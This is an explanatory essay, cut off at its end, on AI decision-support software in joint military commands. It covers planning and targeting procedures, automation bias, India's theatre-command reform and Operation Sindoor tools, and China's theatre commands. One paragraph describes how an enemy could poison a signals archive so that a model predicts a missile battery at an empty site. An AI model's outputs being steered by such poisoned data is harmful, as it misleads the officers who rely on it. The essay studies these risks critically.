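# AI decision support in joint military command

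## Joint commands, how they decide, and where software advises them

A joint command is a military headquarters whose commander directs units from more than one service. Each service (an army, navy or air force) recruits, trains and equips its own units. A theatre command is a joint command responsible for one region or front, and India's current reform aims to create commands of this kind. The staffs of joint commands gather intelligence, write plans and choose targets, and they increasingly pass parts of that work to decision-support systems. This software analyses information and offers assessments, rankings or options, which a person may accept or reject. Many of the newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI). How useful these systems are to a commander depends partly on the software and partly on older questions, such as who may give orders to whom, whether the services' databases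 are compatible, and how long an officer has to check an answer before somebody acts on it.

### Separate services, one commander

Fighting at sea, on land and in the air takes different equipment and years of different training, so most countries built separate services, each with its own schools, budget and chain of command. This separation causes problems when the services have to fight together. An army general who needs a warship moved, for example, may have to ask an admiral. If the admiral refuses, the dispute goes to whoever commands them both, who may be a minister in the capital.

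In December 1945, President Truman told Congress that the United States had paid "a high price" for lacking unified direction of its forces when Japan attacked in 1941 (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 2025). Confusion over who was in charge returned in the failed rescue of American hostages in Iran, in Beirut and in the invasion of Grenada. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), this confusion led to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which strengthened the joint commanders. A joint system already existed formally, but Drummond found in *The Unified Command System and Unity of Command* that the Iran and Grenada operations both departed from it: commanders improvised their staffs and lines of authority, secrecy split the planning into compartments, and service rivalry may have played a part.

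The American services prepare units, and joint commanders command them in operations. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Army's chief of staff has no operational command over deployed Army units. Orders run from the president to the defence secretary to the joint commander.

In a hypothetical case, a country fears an enemy landing on one of its islands, 40 kilometres off its coast. Its navy has four frigates nearby, its air force has two squadrons of strike aircraft, and its army has truck-mounted anti-ship missiles along the shore. If each service has its own commander, the missile crews may hold their fire to avoid hitting the frigates, because nobody can tell them where the ships will be. A single joint commander can order the frigates out of the way so that the crews can fire.

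That order transfers authority, but it doesn't change the services' databases or habits. The missile crews still need radar tracks from the frigates and aircraft, and the services probably bought their radars, radios and databases separately. A ship the navy identified an hour ago may appear on the army's screen as an unknown vessel. The three services also need common procedures that set who may request a strike, in what form and by what hour, and who checks the request.

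In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025) describe their own project at US European Command, a joint command with long-settled authority. They report that a year earlier, no two such American commands shared a capable software platform across their separate networks, and staffs relied on printed reports, slides, emails and phone calls. By April 2025, European Command had connected more than 150 live data sources, mainly in the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled software for fusing intelligence and managing targeting.

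### From a mission to a course of action

Joint planning turns a mission into an order. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) lays out the sequence, and the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* describes much the same sequence in seven steps.

The joint commander on the coast receives a mission to keep the opponent off the island. In mission analysis, the staff list the relevant facts, work out what each one implies, and conclude what action it requires. Suppose the shore missiles reach 100 kilometres and the opponent's landing fleet is gathering in a port 150 kilometres away. The missiles can hit the fleet at sea but not in harbour, so either the aircraft attack the port or the commander waits until the fleet sails. Where facts are missing, the staff make assumptions, for instance that the opponent will not cross in rough weather. NATO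 wants each assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. If one turns out to be false, the plan needs an alternative branch.

Much of this work suits software. It can combine reports on ships, fuel and weather into one picture, and it can keep checking the assumptions after the planners have moved on. Quinn and colleagues want AI agents to do this continuously and alert a watch officer when conditions change. The commander still decides what the mission is for and what risk is tolerable, and NATO expects the commander to take part in the analysis personally.

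The staff then develop several courses of action, which are candidate plans for achieving the mission, and compare them before the commander chooses one. They begin with the opponent's options, picking out the most likely and the most dangerous. They might then propose sending their own frigates forward into the strait under air cover, or holding them behind the island while missiles and aircraft attack the opposing fleet as it crosses. Each proposal has to pass five tests. It must be feasible with the time and forces available, worth the likely losses, complete, clearly different from the other proposals, and suited to the mission. A language model can draft proposals, and ordinary software can check whether there is enough fuel and enough missiles. Deciding whether the island is worth two frigates and their crews takes judgment that no database can supply.

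Planners then analyze each course of action by laying out who does what and when, and wargaming it against the opponent's likely and dangerous options. They might find that frigates in the strait would block the missile crews' line of fire. NATO cautions that wargaming supplies data points about risk and opportunity but neither validates nor invalidates a plan. The same caution applies to a computer that simulates the crossing ten thousand times, because repetition doesn't improve the assumptions about how the opponent behaves. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few combat models other than physics-based ones have been adequately validated. Predicting where a missile will fall is a well-understood problem, but predicting whether an admiral will turn back is not, and no amount of data would remove all of that uncertainty.

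The staff compare the surviving plans, in words, numbers or rank order, against criteria the commander has set. Software can compute the ranking instantly, but the ranking depends on the weight given to each criterion, and it may reverse if the commander cares more about keeping the frigates than about stopping the fleet early. The commander can accept a plan, amend it, merge two of them or send the staff back for another, drawing on their advice and on what NATO calls "personal estimate, experience and judgement". After that, the work is largely drafting again, first of a concept of operations and then of a detailed plan with tasks for each unit.

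### The joint targeting cycle and the kill chain

A plan to attack the landing fleet still leaves open which objects to strike, with what, and in which order. The joint targeting cycle is the repeated procedure by which a joint staff develops, checks, approves, strikes and assesses targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, some of which may overlap. On the invented coast they would run roughly like this:

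| Phase | On the coast | What software can do | What people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander wants the fleet stuck in port and the port usable afterwards | Search databases for targets that fit the objective | The aim, the priorities and the limits |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts study the landing ships, a fuel depot and a clinic beside it | Fuse images and signals, recognise objects, rank candidates, check them against lists | Whether each target is what it seems, and lawful to attack |
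| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners compare bombs and missiles for use on the depot | Predict weapon effects and civilian harm | Whether the estimate fits this depot on this day |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves the target list and the depot goes to the air force | Draft pairings of units and targets, check for clashes | Whether to approve, change or refuse the list |
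| 5. Mission planning and execution | Pilots plan the attack and confirm the target | Track the target, warn of changes | Whether to strike, hold or cancel |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts ask whether the fleet can still sail | Compare images from before and after | Whether the strike served the aim, and whether to repeat it |

In phase 2, validation checks whether a target meets the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may shoot. The clinic belongs on the no-strike list, which holds objects that the law or the rules protect. A computer can compare a target with that list faster than a clerk can, but the comparison will not flag the clinic if nobody added it to the list.

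The commander can also ask outside analysts to vet a doubtful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the intelligence agencies. When a strike may kill or injure civilians, however, they do not allow the decision to rest solely on a mechanistic or numeric process, or on casualty estimates alone.

Planned targets allow time for all this. When a drone spots an unexpected target, such as a missile launcher on a truck on the opponent's shore, the staff use a quicker sequence within phase 5, called the kill chain. The drone detects the truck (find), other sensors confirm what and where it is (fix), and somebody keeps it in view (track). The staff then validate it as a target, check the restrictions, estimate civilian harm, pick a weapon and obtain approval (target). An aircraft attacks (engage), and the drone checks the result (assess).

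The Joint Chiefs note that the "target" step can be slow because it must satisfy many requirements. That makes it a tempting place to save time, but it also contains most of the legal and civilian safeguards. Better sensors can shorten the search for the truck without removing any safeguard. A shorter approval step may be just as careful if software has only gathered the documents, but it may also mean that nobody read them.

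### Kinds of software

A decision-support system gives its output to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that selects and engages targets without human input at the time. The difference depends on whether a person selects the target and has little to do with how sophisticated the system is. Software that ranks twelve ships for an officer is decision support. A missile that flies into an area and picks one ship out of a group is an autonomous weapon. Militaries have had such missiles for decades, some with quite simple electronics.

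A decision-support system can move towards the other category without any change to its code. According to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system gives people a risk score based on their phone records, social connections and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that officers checked its output extensively before October 2023 and far less afterwards, when policy changed. Israel maintains that a human operator approves every lethal action. Both accounts could be true, because an operator can approve a recommendation in a few seconds, much less time than it takes to examine it.

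Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones relied on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. European Command still uses a similar tool, a matrix of "if/and/then" conditions that officers used to track in PowerPoint and that now draws on live data. In a coastal scenario, one rule might be that if ten landing ships leave port, the sea is calm, and the aircraft are ready, then the commander must decide whether to attack. Anyone can read the rule and see why it triggered an alert. The rule fails when the opponent does something its writers didn't imagine, such as loading the troops onto civilian ferries.

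With machine learning, developers train a system on examples instead of writing the rules. Such a system can recognise a landing ship in a blurred radar image, even though nobody could write adequate rules for doing so. These systems typically do worse when the setting changes. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston, which may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Users do not always notice the decline.

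Language models, a branch of machine learning, produce text such as briefings, draft orders and answers to questions. They can produce fluent falsehoods, and their explanations may not match how they arrived at a recommendation. Research that Probasco and colleagues cite found that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. The models' breadth is also a problem, because an officer who gets a good summary from a chatbot may then ask it for a battle plan, a use that perhaps nobody has tested.

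Commercial products mix all of these. Palantir, which built most of Maven, advertises its MetaConstellation platform as combining image recognition, alerts that follow rules set by the user, and questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues argue from cases like this that critics and regulators should name the particular system and its use, since an objection to one kind may not apply to another. That seems right, and the distinction also matters for checking, because an officer who doubts an alert needs to know whether to reread a rule, look at the picture or trace a sentence back to a report.

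### Following advice and rejecting it

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a driver might trust a navigation app over her own knowledge of local streets, even though the app is often wrong there. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when the driver follows the app's directions past a sign that says the road is closed. In an error of omission, a person fails to act or check because the automation raised no alert, as when the app gives no speed warning outside a school and the driver never looks for the sign.

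Algorithm aversion, the reverse, is rejecting automated advice that is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, after one bad detour, a commuter might ignore her navigation app for a month and sit in traffic it would have helped her avoid. Calibrated reliance means following advice about as often as its reliability in that situation justifies. A driver with calibrated reliance trusts the app on motorways, where its traffic data are good, but checks the route when it sends her down a farm track.

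The words "in the case at hand" are important to that definition. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and an officer accepts 90. The acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but if the officer picks the ten rejections at random, about nine of the ten wrong recommendations are still accepted and about nine right ones are rejected. That makes about 18 mistakes, where accepting everything would have made ten. The rate at which a headquarters' staff overrule the system therefore shows little about how well they check it. Measuring whether they reject the bad advice requires cases with known right answers, as in the West Point experiment that measured both over-reliance and rejection.

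### The case for speed

Military interest in these systems rests largely on the argument that whoever decides and acts sooner leaves the opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. The American colonel John Boyd described this decision cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), where to orient is to make sense of the situation. If the landing fleet needs six hours to cross and the joint staff needs eight to agree on a strike, the troops will land before the staff agrees, however good the plan is. Probasco and colleagues recall a rule made famous by the American general Colin Powell, that commanders should decide with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information, because beyond that they tend to decide too late.

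Software may also reduce the number of staff a command needs. Quinn and colleagues report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in recent experiments, matched the capability of a 2,000-person targeting cell with 20 people. That comparison covers only targeting capability and doesn't show whether the smaller cell would miss mistakes that the larger one would catch.

The same three officers criticise how the Pentagon has pursued speed. They argue that its main programmes have concentrated on the kill chain and so have improved control, which is directing and monitoring action after a decision, rather than command, which is making the decision. A strike on one truck depends on a handful of conditions, while committing a reserve force or launching an amphibious operation can depend on hundreds of interdependent ones. On the coast, a faster kill chain might destroy every truck and barge the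 sensors find without helping the commander judge whether the fleet is a feint and the real landing will come elsewhere.

Their remedy is more software for planning, logistics and monitoring. They have a stake in the project, and the benefits they report, mostly connected data and saved staff hours, don't show that commanders made better decisions. Probasco and colleagues are more cautious. They want the speed and number of decisions to match the quality of the tools and the process around them, and they warn that organisations may treat faster software as a reason to hurry or to cut staff.

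A commander need not use time saved in planning to attack earlier. When a headquarters plans before its subordinates do, NATO advises it to use no more than a third of the available time, leaving them the rest to plan and prepare. With 24 hours before the fleet can sail, the joint staff may take eight. If software cuts that to two, the commander can strike six hours sooner, give the pilots and missile crews six more hours to prepare, or have someone recheck the target list.

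## India: theatre commands and the AI tools built before them

India is still deciding whether to put its army, navy and air force units under joint regional commanders. Meanwhile, the services have built their own AI and networked command tools and used several in a four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, which India calls Operation Sindoor.

### Seventeen commands and a plan for three

The Indian army and air force each run seven commands, and the navy runs three. According to Business Standard's *Where's the theatre-command plan headed?* (2026), their boundaries follow old administrative lines rather than present threats. A war with China or Pakistan could therefore involve several commands, with no single officer in charge of the whole fight. Two other commands already combine the services, one in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands and one for nuclear forces.

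The reform grew out of the 1999 Kargil War with Pakistan, after which a review committee criticised coordination between the army and the air force and recommended appointing a chief of defence staff. A second committee proposed three theatre commands in 2016, the year China created its own. India's government created the post of chief of defence staff in 2019. Its first holder, General Bipin Rawat, made theatre commands his main project. But he called the air force a "support arm", and airmen feared the reform would subordinate them to the army. His successor, General Anil Chauhan, moved more slowly and sought consensus. He finished a blueprint before stepping down in May 2026, and General N. S. Raja Subramani took over.

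The blueprint has three theatres. The last column of the table rests on press reports.

| Theatre command | Headquarters | Responsibility | Service likely to lead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | Lucknow | The border with China | Army |
| Western | Jaipur | The border with Pakistan | Air force |
| Maritime | Thiruvananthapuram | Both coasts and the Indian Ocean | Navy |

A four-star officer would lead each theatre, with a deputy from a different service. The service chiefs also hold four-star rank, and Republic World's *Learning From ‘Op Sindoor’* reports that agreeing on this equality took intense discussion. The rank matters because a theatre commander junior to the air chief would find it hard to refuse the air chief's wishes about aircraft. Longer, staggered terms replaced an earlier idea of rotating the commands every 18 months.

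Chauhan described the principle as separating "force application" from "force generation". At present the air chief buys fighters, trains their pilots and directs them in war. Under the plan, the air chief would still buy the fighters and train the pilots, but the western theatre commander would decide what the squadrons in that theatre attacked. The American services and joint commands divide their work in much the same way.

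The Cabinet Committee on Security, which the prime minister chairs, makes the final decision. By mid-2026, according to Republic World, the defence minister had approved the plan in principle and the service chiefs had endorsed it. On 23 October the defence secretary said the blueprint was ready and awaited approval "at the highest level", Bhattacharjya reported in *'Political leadership' clear on theatre commands, says defence secretary*. Two days later NDTV reported in *'Need India-Specific Model'* that disagreement among the services had stalled progress, but it could not establish whether the ministry was still following Chauhan's version.

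Public statements became more optimistic in November. Webindia123's *Theatre Commands are operational imperative, not administrative requirement* (2026) reported that Subramani called theatre commands "an operational imperative", and that the new air chief, Ashutosh Dixit, said everybody was on board and only a few details remained. But the committee had still not decided by 2 December, Bhattacharjya reported in *No immediate plan to form an Indian Ocean command, says Navy chief*. That day, the navy chief said his service's structure was "quite all right for the time being", which suggests that some of the remaining details concern the maritime theatre.

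### Who would control the fighters

India has about 29 fighter squadrons but is authorised to have 42, according to Outlook India's *‘A Stealth Aircraft’s Arrival Is Not Capability’*. The air force has ordered 180 light fighters to rebuild its numbers. However, A. P. Singh, Dixit's predecessor as air chief, acknowledged in Business Standard's *For the IAF, jointness has never been a new idea* (2026) that deliveries had not begun.

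Singh opposes dividing this fleet because refuelling in the air and long-range weapons let a fighter based in one region fight in another, so commanders can mass aircraft wherever the threat is greatest. If the government gave 13 squadrons to the western theatre, 12 to the northern and four to the maritime, the western commander would start a war with Pakistan alone with fewer than half of India's fighters and would have to ask for the rest. *Joint planning centre vs theatre commands* (Kakar, 2025) describes the air force's fear that theatre commanders would block such transfers. Refuelling tankers and airborne radar aircraft are scarcer than fighters, and splitting them three ways could leave each theatre with too few to keep one in the air.

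In August 2025 Singh proposed a joint planning and operations centre in Delhi under the chief of defence staff. He argued that it would not work for commanders to sit elsewhere and take directions by telephone (Asianet Newsable, 2025). A year later he said the air force did not oppose theatre commands but wanted India to first identify what was wrong with the present system and then change it in steps (The Week, 2026).

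The seriousness of the shortage depends on how permanently squadrons would be divided among the theatres. The Australia India Institute's *India's rocky path to establishing joint theatre commands* puts the requirement for fixed deployments at 42 squadrons or more, which India will not have for many years. But a theatre commander could also hold squadrons on loan. In Business Standard's account of the blueprint, a vice-chief of defence staff has operational authority over the three theatres. That officer could presumably move aircraft between them. The western commander would then have unified control of whatever forces were assigned, but could not plan a long campaign with confidence if Delhi might withdraw six squadrons on the second day.

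Supporters and sceptics of theatre commands both cite Operation Sindoor. The three service chiefs coordinated it from an improvised joint set-up in the army's war room, and Republic World says the improvisation proves that India needs permanent joint headquarters. Singh drew the opposite lesson, saying that central allocation and quick reallocation of critical resources had proved decisive. The conflict can support both readings because it lasted four days and involved one front, so the three chiefs could run it together. If China had attacked at the same time, they would have had to direct two campaigns while also keeping their services supplied and manned. A theatre commander would help most in that situation, but a fixed division of the fighters could also do the most harm.

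### The air defence network

The services had integrated their air defences further than anything else. The air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS) combines data from radars and other sensors into a single picture of what is flying. It runs on a digital network that the air force introduced in 2010, according to NDTV's *Guardians Of The Sky*. The army's equivalent is Akashteer, a vehicle-mounted system that gathers data from army radars and passes a common picture to control rooms and air defence guns. The navy's is Trigun, and the three systems exchange data.

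A gun crew with only its own radar has seconds to decide whether an object approaching at low altitude is a Pakistani drone or an Indian helicopter. If an air force radar has tracked the object since it took off from an Indian base, the network can show this on the crew's screen before anyone fires. Akashteer also helps choose the weapon. Officials told the Deccan Herald that the army used it at six nodes on the western front to spot drones and engage them with the closest weapon.

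Dixit said in December 2026 that the sensors of all three services had formed one air defence picture at the IACCS nodes during the conflict, according to Business Standard's *Today's battlespace shifts, need adaptable combat capabilities*. The army and air force had connected Akashteer to IACCS only a few months before the conflict, and CAPSS's *IACCS*, published after the fighting, reported 107 control centres delivered out of more than 400 on order.

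The government has made much larger claims. The Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer* credits the system with stopping "every inbound projectile" and with striking faster than anything else in the world. It doesn't give the number of drones and missiles fired or the number that flew where Akashteer had no node, and it doesn't compare Akashteer with any other system. The network may well have performed very well, but the government's account doesn't show it.

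It is also unclear how much of this was AI. Financial Express calls Akashteer AI-enabled, while the Press Information Bureau mostly calls it automated. Conventional software can merge radar tracks and find the nearest gun, so even a perfect record would provide little evidence about machine learning. The bureau also refers to "automated, real-time engagement decisions" without explaining whether an officer approved each shot, so it is unclear whether Akashteer only supported officers' decisions or sometimes acted as an autonomous weapon.

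When gun crews share one picture, a failure at a node can leave many of them without it. The air force has since invited an Indian state-run company to refurbish IACCS equipment at seven locations "to mitigate single point of failure", according to RNA Media's *India Upgrades Command System After Operation Sindoor*.

### The army's 26 years of signals

The army's main AI tools dealt with targets on the ground. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who directed the army's information systems during the conflict, described them to reporters in October 2025. The army combined 23 applications to give one picture of operations, intelligence and logistics, and used small language models to collate and analyse data, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). The software also produced heat maps that staff at a joint operational control centre used to prioritise needs. A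 weather application forecast the wind deep inside Pakistan so that artillery crews could correct their aim.

The best-known tool analyses electronic intelligence. Radars and radios transmit on characteristic frequencies, and Indian agencies had recorded these emissions for 26 years, along with each piece of equipment's movements and the Pakistani unit that had it. When a receiver picks up a new signal, software can compare it with the archive and suggest what is transmitting and who probably owns it. Live feeds from drones, radars and satellites then narrow down the equipment's current location. A commander sees the result on a single screen, and the navy and air force can use the same data, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*.

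A long archive helps identify equipment, because an old radar transmits in much the same way from year to year. It is less reliable for predicting where a unit will go, because most of those 26 years were peacetime or minor skirmishes, and a missile battery that expects an attack may leave its usual site and switch off its transmitters. Troops on foot emit few signals. When reporters asked whether AI had located enemy infantry, Sahni referred to "reasonably assured models", satellite tracking and live feeds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. He gave no percentage in that answer.

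### What the 94 per cent measures

Sahni gave a figure of 94 per cent accuracy for the system as a whole, but accounts of his briefing disagree about what it measures. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he applies it to working out where a particular gun or missile unit "would be located on the border". The Tribune's account applies it to "locating and enabling targeting". Rediff reports that he claimed "over 90 per cent" for tracking Pakistan's sensors, their signatures and the units they belong to. The headline of The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* treats it as the rate of successful hits.

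Accuracy in identifying a target is different from accuracy in locating it or hitting it. Software can identify a radar correctly but place it in the wrong valley, and a shell can miss a gun even when the software has the gun's position right.

Suppose the figure does refer to locations, and that Pakistan had 100 guns near the border. If the software reported 50 positions and 47 were correct, 94 per cent of its reports would be right, but it would have missed 53 guns. An officer who assumed an area was safe because the screen showed no guns there would be making an error of omission.

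Software that scores the same percentage can also produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 possible launcher sites contained a launcher, and the software judged 94 per cent of the occupied sites and 94 per cent of the empty ones correctly, it would flag about 19 launchers and 59 empty sites. If an officer approved strikes on every flagged site, roughly three quarters of them would hit places with no launcher.

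Accuracy also depends on how far off a position can be and still count as correct. A position that is 500 metres out may be good enough for sending a drone to look, but it is useless for aiming most artillery. The army would also need to find out where the guns really were, on territory it did not control. Photographs taken after a strike can confirm some positions. But if analysts score only the positions they attacked or photographed, which were probably the ones they felt surest about, the software will look more accurate than it is.

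To judge the claim, an evaluator would need the number of predictions, the permitted error in metres and the method of confirmation, with separate results for units that had moved or gone silent. The test cases could not come from the model's training data. The evaluator would also want to know how well experienced analysts did with the same signals and no model, since they may have been nearly as good. None of this is public. Financial Express quotes a February 2026 report by the Council for Strategic and Defence Research, a think tank, which found that performance metrics remain classified. The army has an obvious reason for secrecy, because Pakistan could use a published list of errors to learn how to hide. An evaluator with security clearance could check the figure without publishing the errors.

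Even less information is available on whether officers checked the advice. Sahni said that the army kept a "human in the loop" throughout, meaning that people stayed involved in decisions. When a reporter asked whether the army relied too much on AI, he replied that it was adopting the technology responsibly and in phases, under human control. He did not say how many of the software's suggestions officers rejected, or how often they were right to do so.

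### Separate tools and a missing data standard

The air defence systems could work together partly because an air picture needs only a few facts about each object, such as its position, height and speed, and whether it is friendly. A ground target needs a longer record of what the object is, who saw it and when, how sure they were, and which protected buildings stand nearby. Each service may keep that record differently.

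In September 2026 Subramani said that the services had kept their data in separate silos and were working on their data schemas so that they could share it, according to NDTV's *AI Will Transform Battlefield In All Aspects* (2026). A schema defines what a database records and what each entry means. Suppose the army marks a target "confirmed" when two sensors detect it, while the air force does so only when it has a photograph of the target less than an hour old. A program that merged the two databases could list one truck twice, or show a pilot an army report from the morning as if it were a recent photograph. A better AI model would not fix these errors if neither service had recorded the details needed to correct them.

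In early 2026 the army was also doing more basic groundwork, converting paper and isolated records in its brigades and higher formations into digital ones, according to an interview with Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, Sahni's successor in information systems, in *The future in the present* (Bhattacharjya, 2026). Software to forecast the outcome of operations or the supplies they would need was still in development.

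The army already has Ekam, a platform for chat and office work on its secure networks, and Sama Drishti, which answers commanders' questions in ordinary language. Sama Drishti retrieves only data that the user's role permits. It can help an army commander find out which of his brigades are short of fuel, but its answer on how many aircraft could support them tomorrow depends on what the air force has chosen to share. The air force is developing decision support at its AI centre, UDAAN, and the navy opened an AI laboratory in March 2025, according to The Indian Express. Each service can improve its own work this way without waiting for the cabinet.

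Sharing data would not settle which targets come first. Suppose the army's software ranks a missile battery first because it threatens a brigade, the air force's ranks a radar first because it threatens aircraft, and only one squadron is free. Each ranking may be correct for its own service. In May 2025 the chiefs could settle such a conflict face to face. A theatre commander could settle it in advance by setting one order of priorities for all three services, which software could then use to rank targets. A joint tool built before anyone has that authority must either show the services' lists side by side or combine them using weights that a programmer picked.

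Even with that authority, a new headquarters in Jaipur could open with three incompatible databases. The link between Akashteer and IACCS shows that the services can agree on a common format for one job while they still argue about command. Extending that agreement to ground targets seems worth doing now, whatever the cabinet decides. The common format need not cover all data. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told an air force conference that "uniformity cannot be imposed where it does not fit", in remarks carried by DRDO, the defence ministry's research organisation. The navy can keep its own format for submarine sonar recordings, but the services need a shared one for the location of a missile launcher that any of them might attack.

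### Who decides, and who tests the software

Subramani said in September 2026 that "no force can survive without utilizing AI", but that "the decision has to be made by the commander", according to Mint's *‘No force can survive without utilizing AI’*. He told another audience that month that AI would offer the commander options, as Zee News' *AI on the battlefield, $30,000 drones and no safe zones* reported.

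The principle is harder to apply while India has 17 commands. A strike that uses the army's intelligence and the air force's aircraft involves at least two commanders, and each may assume the other has checked the target. Subramani also wants AI to keep working at the front when communications with headquarters fail. The commander who decides would then be a junior officer with less time and fewer analysts. In his reported statement, Subramani sets no minimum for what a commander must examine before accepting an option.

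The army may not hold to the principle indefinitely. Chhibber said the army keeps humans either in the loop or "on the loop", which usually means supervising a system that can act by itself. He said in the same interview that work on "fully autonomous combat roles" was in progress, and Bhattacharjya reported that the army might later use AI to make lethal decisions independently.

Subramani also warned about poisoned data, which an enemy has corrupted to mislead the software. Pakistan could, for example, corrupt an archive of radio emissions by parking a spare transmitter at an empty site every summer until India's model learned to predict a missile battery there. An officer who saw only the model's conclusion would have no reason to doubt it.

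India has a framework for testing such systems, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), which the military launched in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, ETAI sets risk-based criteria for assessing a system and comes with guidelines for developers and evaluators on how to meet them. The defence ministry also set up a Defence AI Council for strategic guidance and a Defence AI Project Agency to help put that guidance into practice (Gowri, 2025).

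Evaluators could use ETAI to check the 94 per cent figure and to test the archive against decoys. But its five headings concern the software, and none refers directly to whether an officer under pressure notices a wrong answer. The accounts of Sahni's briefing in The Tribune, ThePrint and Rediff do not mention an ETAI assessment of any of the 23 applications. An earlier assessment might not have been enough for the electronic intelligence tool, because the army modified the tool during the four-day conflict, "in record time" according to The Tribune. Evaluators would have had to test the new version within those four days.

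## China: joint theatre commands and the search for machine advice to commanders

China replaced its regional headquarters with joint theatre commands in 2016. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes all of China's armed services, fought its last major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Hardly any serving officers have commanded units in battle, and the old structure gave them little chance to practise joint command. Some Chinese military writers hope that AI can make up for part of this lack of experience, but the least experienced officers, who most need advice, may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

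### From seven regions to five theatres

The seven military regions that preceded the theatres mostly handled administration. As Burke and Chan explain in *Coming to a (New) Theater Near You* (2019), Beijing planned to run any war through a temporary headquarters drawn from its General Staff Department, as it had against Vietnam. The officers who would direct a war therefore had little chance to exercise with the forces they would lead. A region's naval and air commanders served as deputies to the regional commander, but in peacetime they also reported to their service chiefs in Beijing.

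The reform gave operations to the theatres and left the services to build forces, much the same division as in the United States. The theatres and the services both answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that controls the armed forces and that Xi Jinping chairs. The Center for the Study of Chinese Military Affairs (2016) identifies the services' control of peacetime operations as a key weakness of the old system.

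| Task | Before the reform | Since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Directing operations in peacetime | The services | The theatre commands |
| Directing a war | A temporary headquarters | The theatre's permanent joint operations command centre |
| Building forces | Partly the military regions | The services |
| Mobilisation | The military regions | A department of the Central Military Commission |
| Control of nuclear missiles | The Central Military Commission | The Central Military Commission |

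The coastal commands (Northern, Eastern and Southern) each received a fleet. Burke and Chan could not establish exactly who commands the conventional missile brigades, though they expected theatre commanders to control them in war. The new chain of command did not connect the services' computers. Before the reform, each service had built robust systems for passing orders up and down its own ranks, but not across to the other services.

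The fleets became theatre command navies in 2018, and in 2024 the PLA abolished and reorganised its Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, according to Exovera (2024). The loss of senior officers has been more serious. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector, and full generals led only the Eastern and Central theatres, according to Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

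### Machines in place of experience

The PLA calls its adoption of AI "intelligentization". In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, the Japanese colonel Takagi (2025) surveyed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in the PLA Daily, the commission's official newspaper. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization and 40 dealt with decision-making. Some writers expected AI advice to develop in three phases. First, commanders would use a language model trained on historical wars to find similar cases. Next, the model would turn a commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. Finally, AI would dominate decisions from planning to combat.

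The first phase has an obvious appeal for an army without recent wars, because its officers could learn from other countries' wars. The argument for the third phase draws on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and beat an earlier program that had learned from human games. Some PLA writers infer that AI could likewise learn to predict wars without any human experience of them. That inference is weak because a simulated landing is only as good as its designers' assumptions. The rules of Go are complete and known, so AlphaZero could practise under the same conditions as a real game.

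Foreign analysts connect the PLA's interest in AI more directly to weak officers. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) describes war games, predictive modelling and algorithm-driven planning as China's substitute for combat experience. According to DT Next, a Pentagon report listed commander proficiency among the PLA's significant deficiencies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) adds that the PLA may want decision support because it does not trust its officers' judgement.

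Lim disputes that the PLA has accepted machines as substitutes for commanders. Searching PLA Daily by keyword, Lim found that the number of articles reserving final authority or responsibility for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, and found almost no support for substitution. The third phase in Takagi's survey is hard to reconcile with this, although it may represent only a few writers. The newspaper prints only what the commission authorises, so neither survey shows what officers privately believe. The two views may be compatible in practice, because a commander can keep full authority over a decision while software supplies most of the knowledge behind it.

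### What the PLA has asked for

Some requests concern small units. Probasco and colleagues noted one in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* for a "battalion and company command decision-making model" and software for teaming people with machines. *China's Military AI Wish List* draws on a much larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

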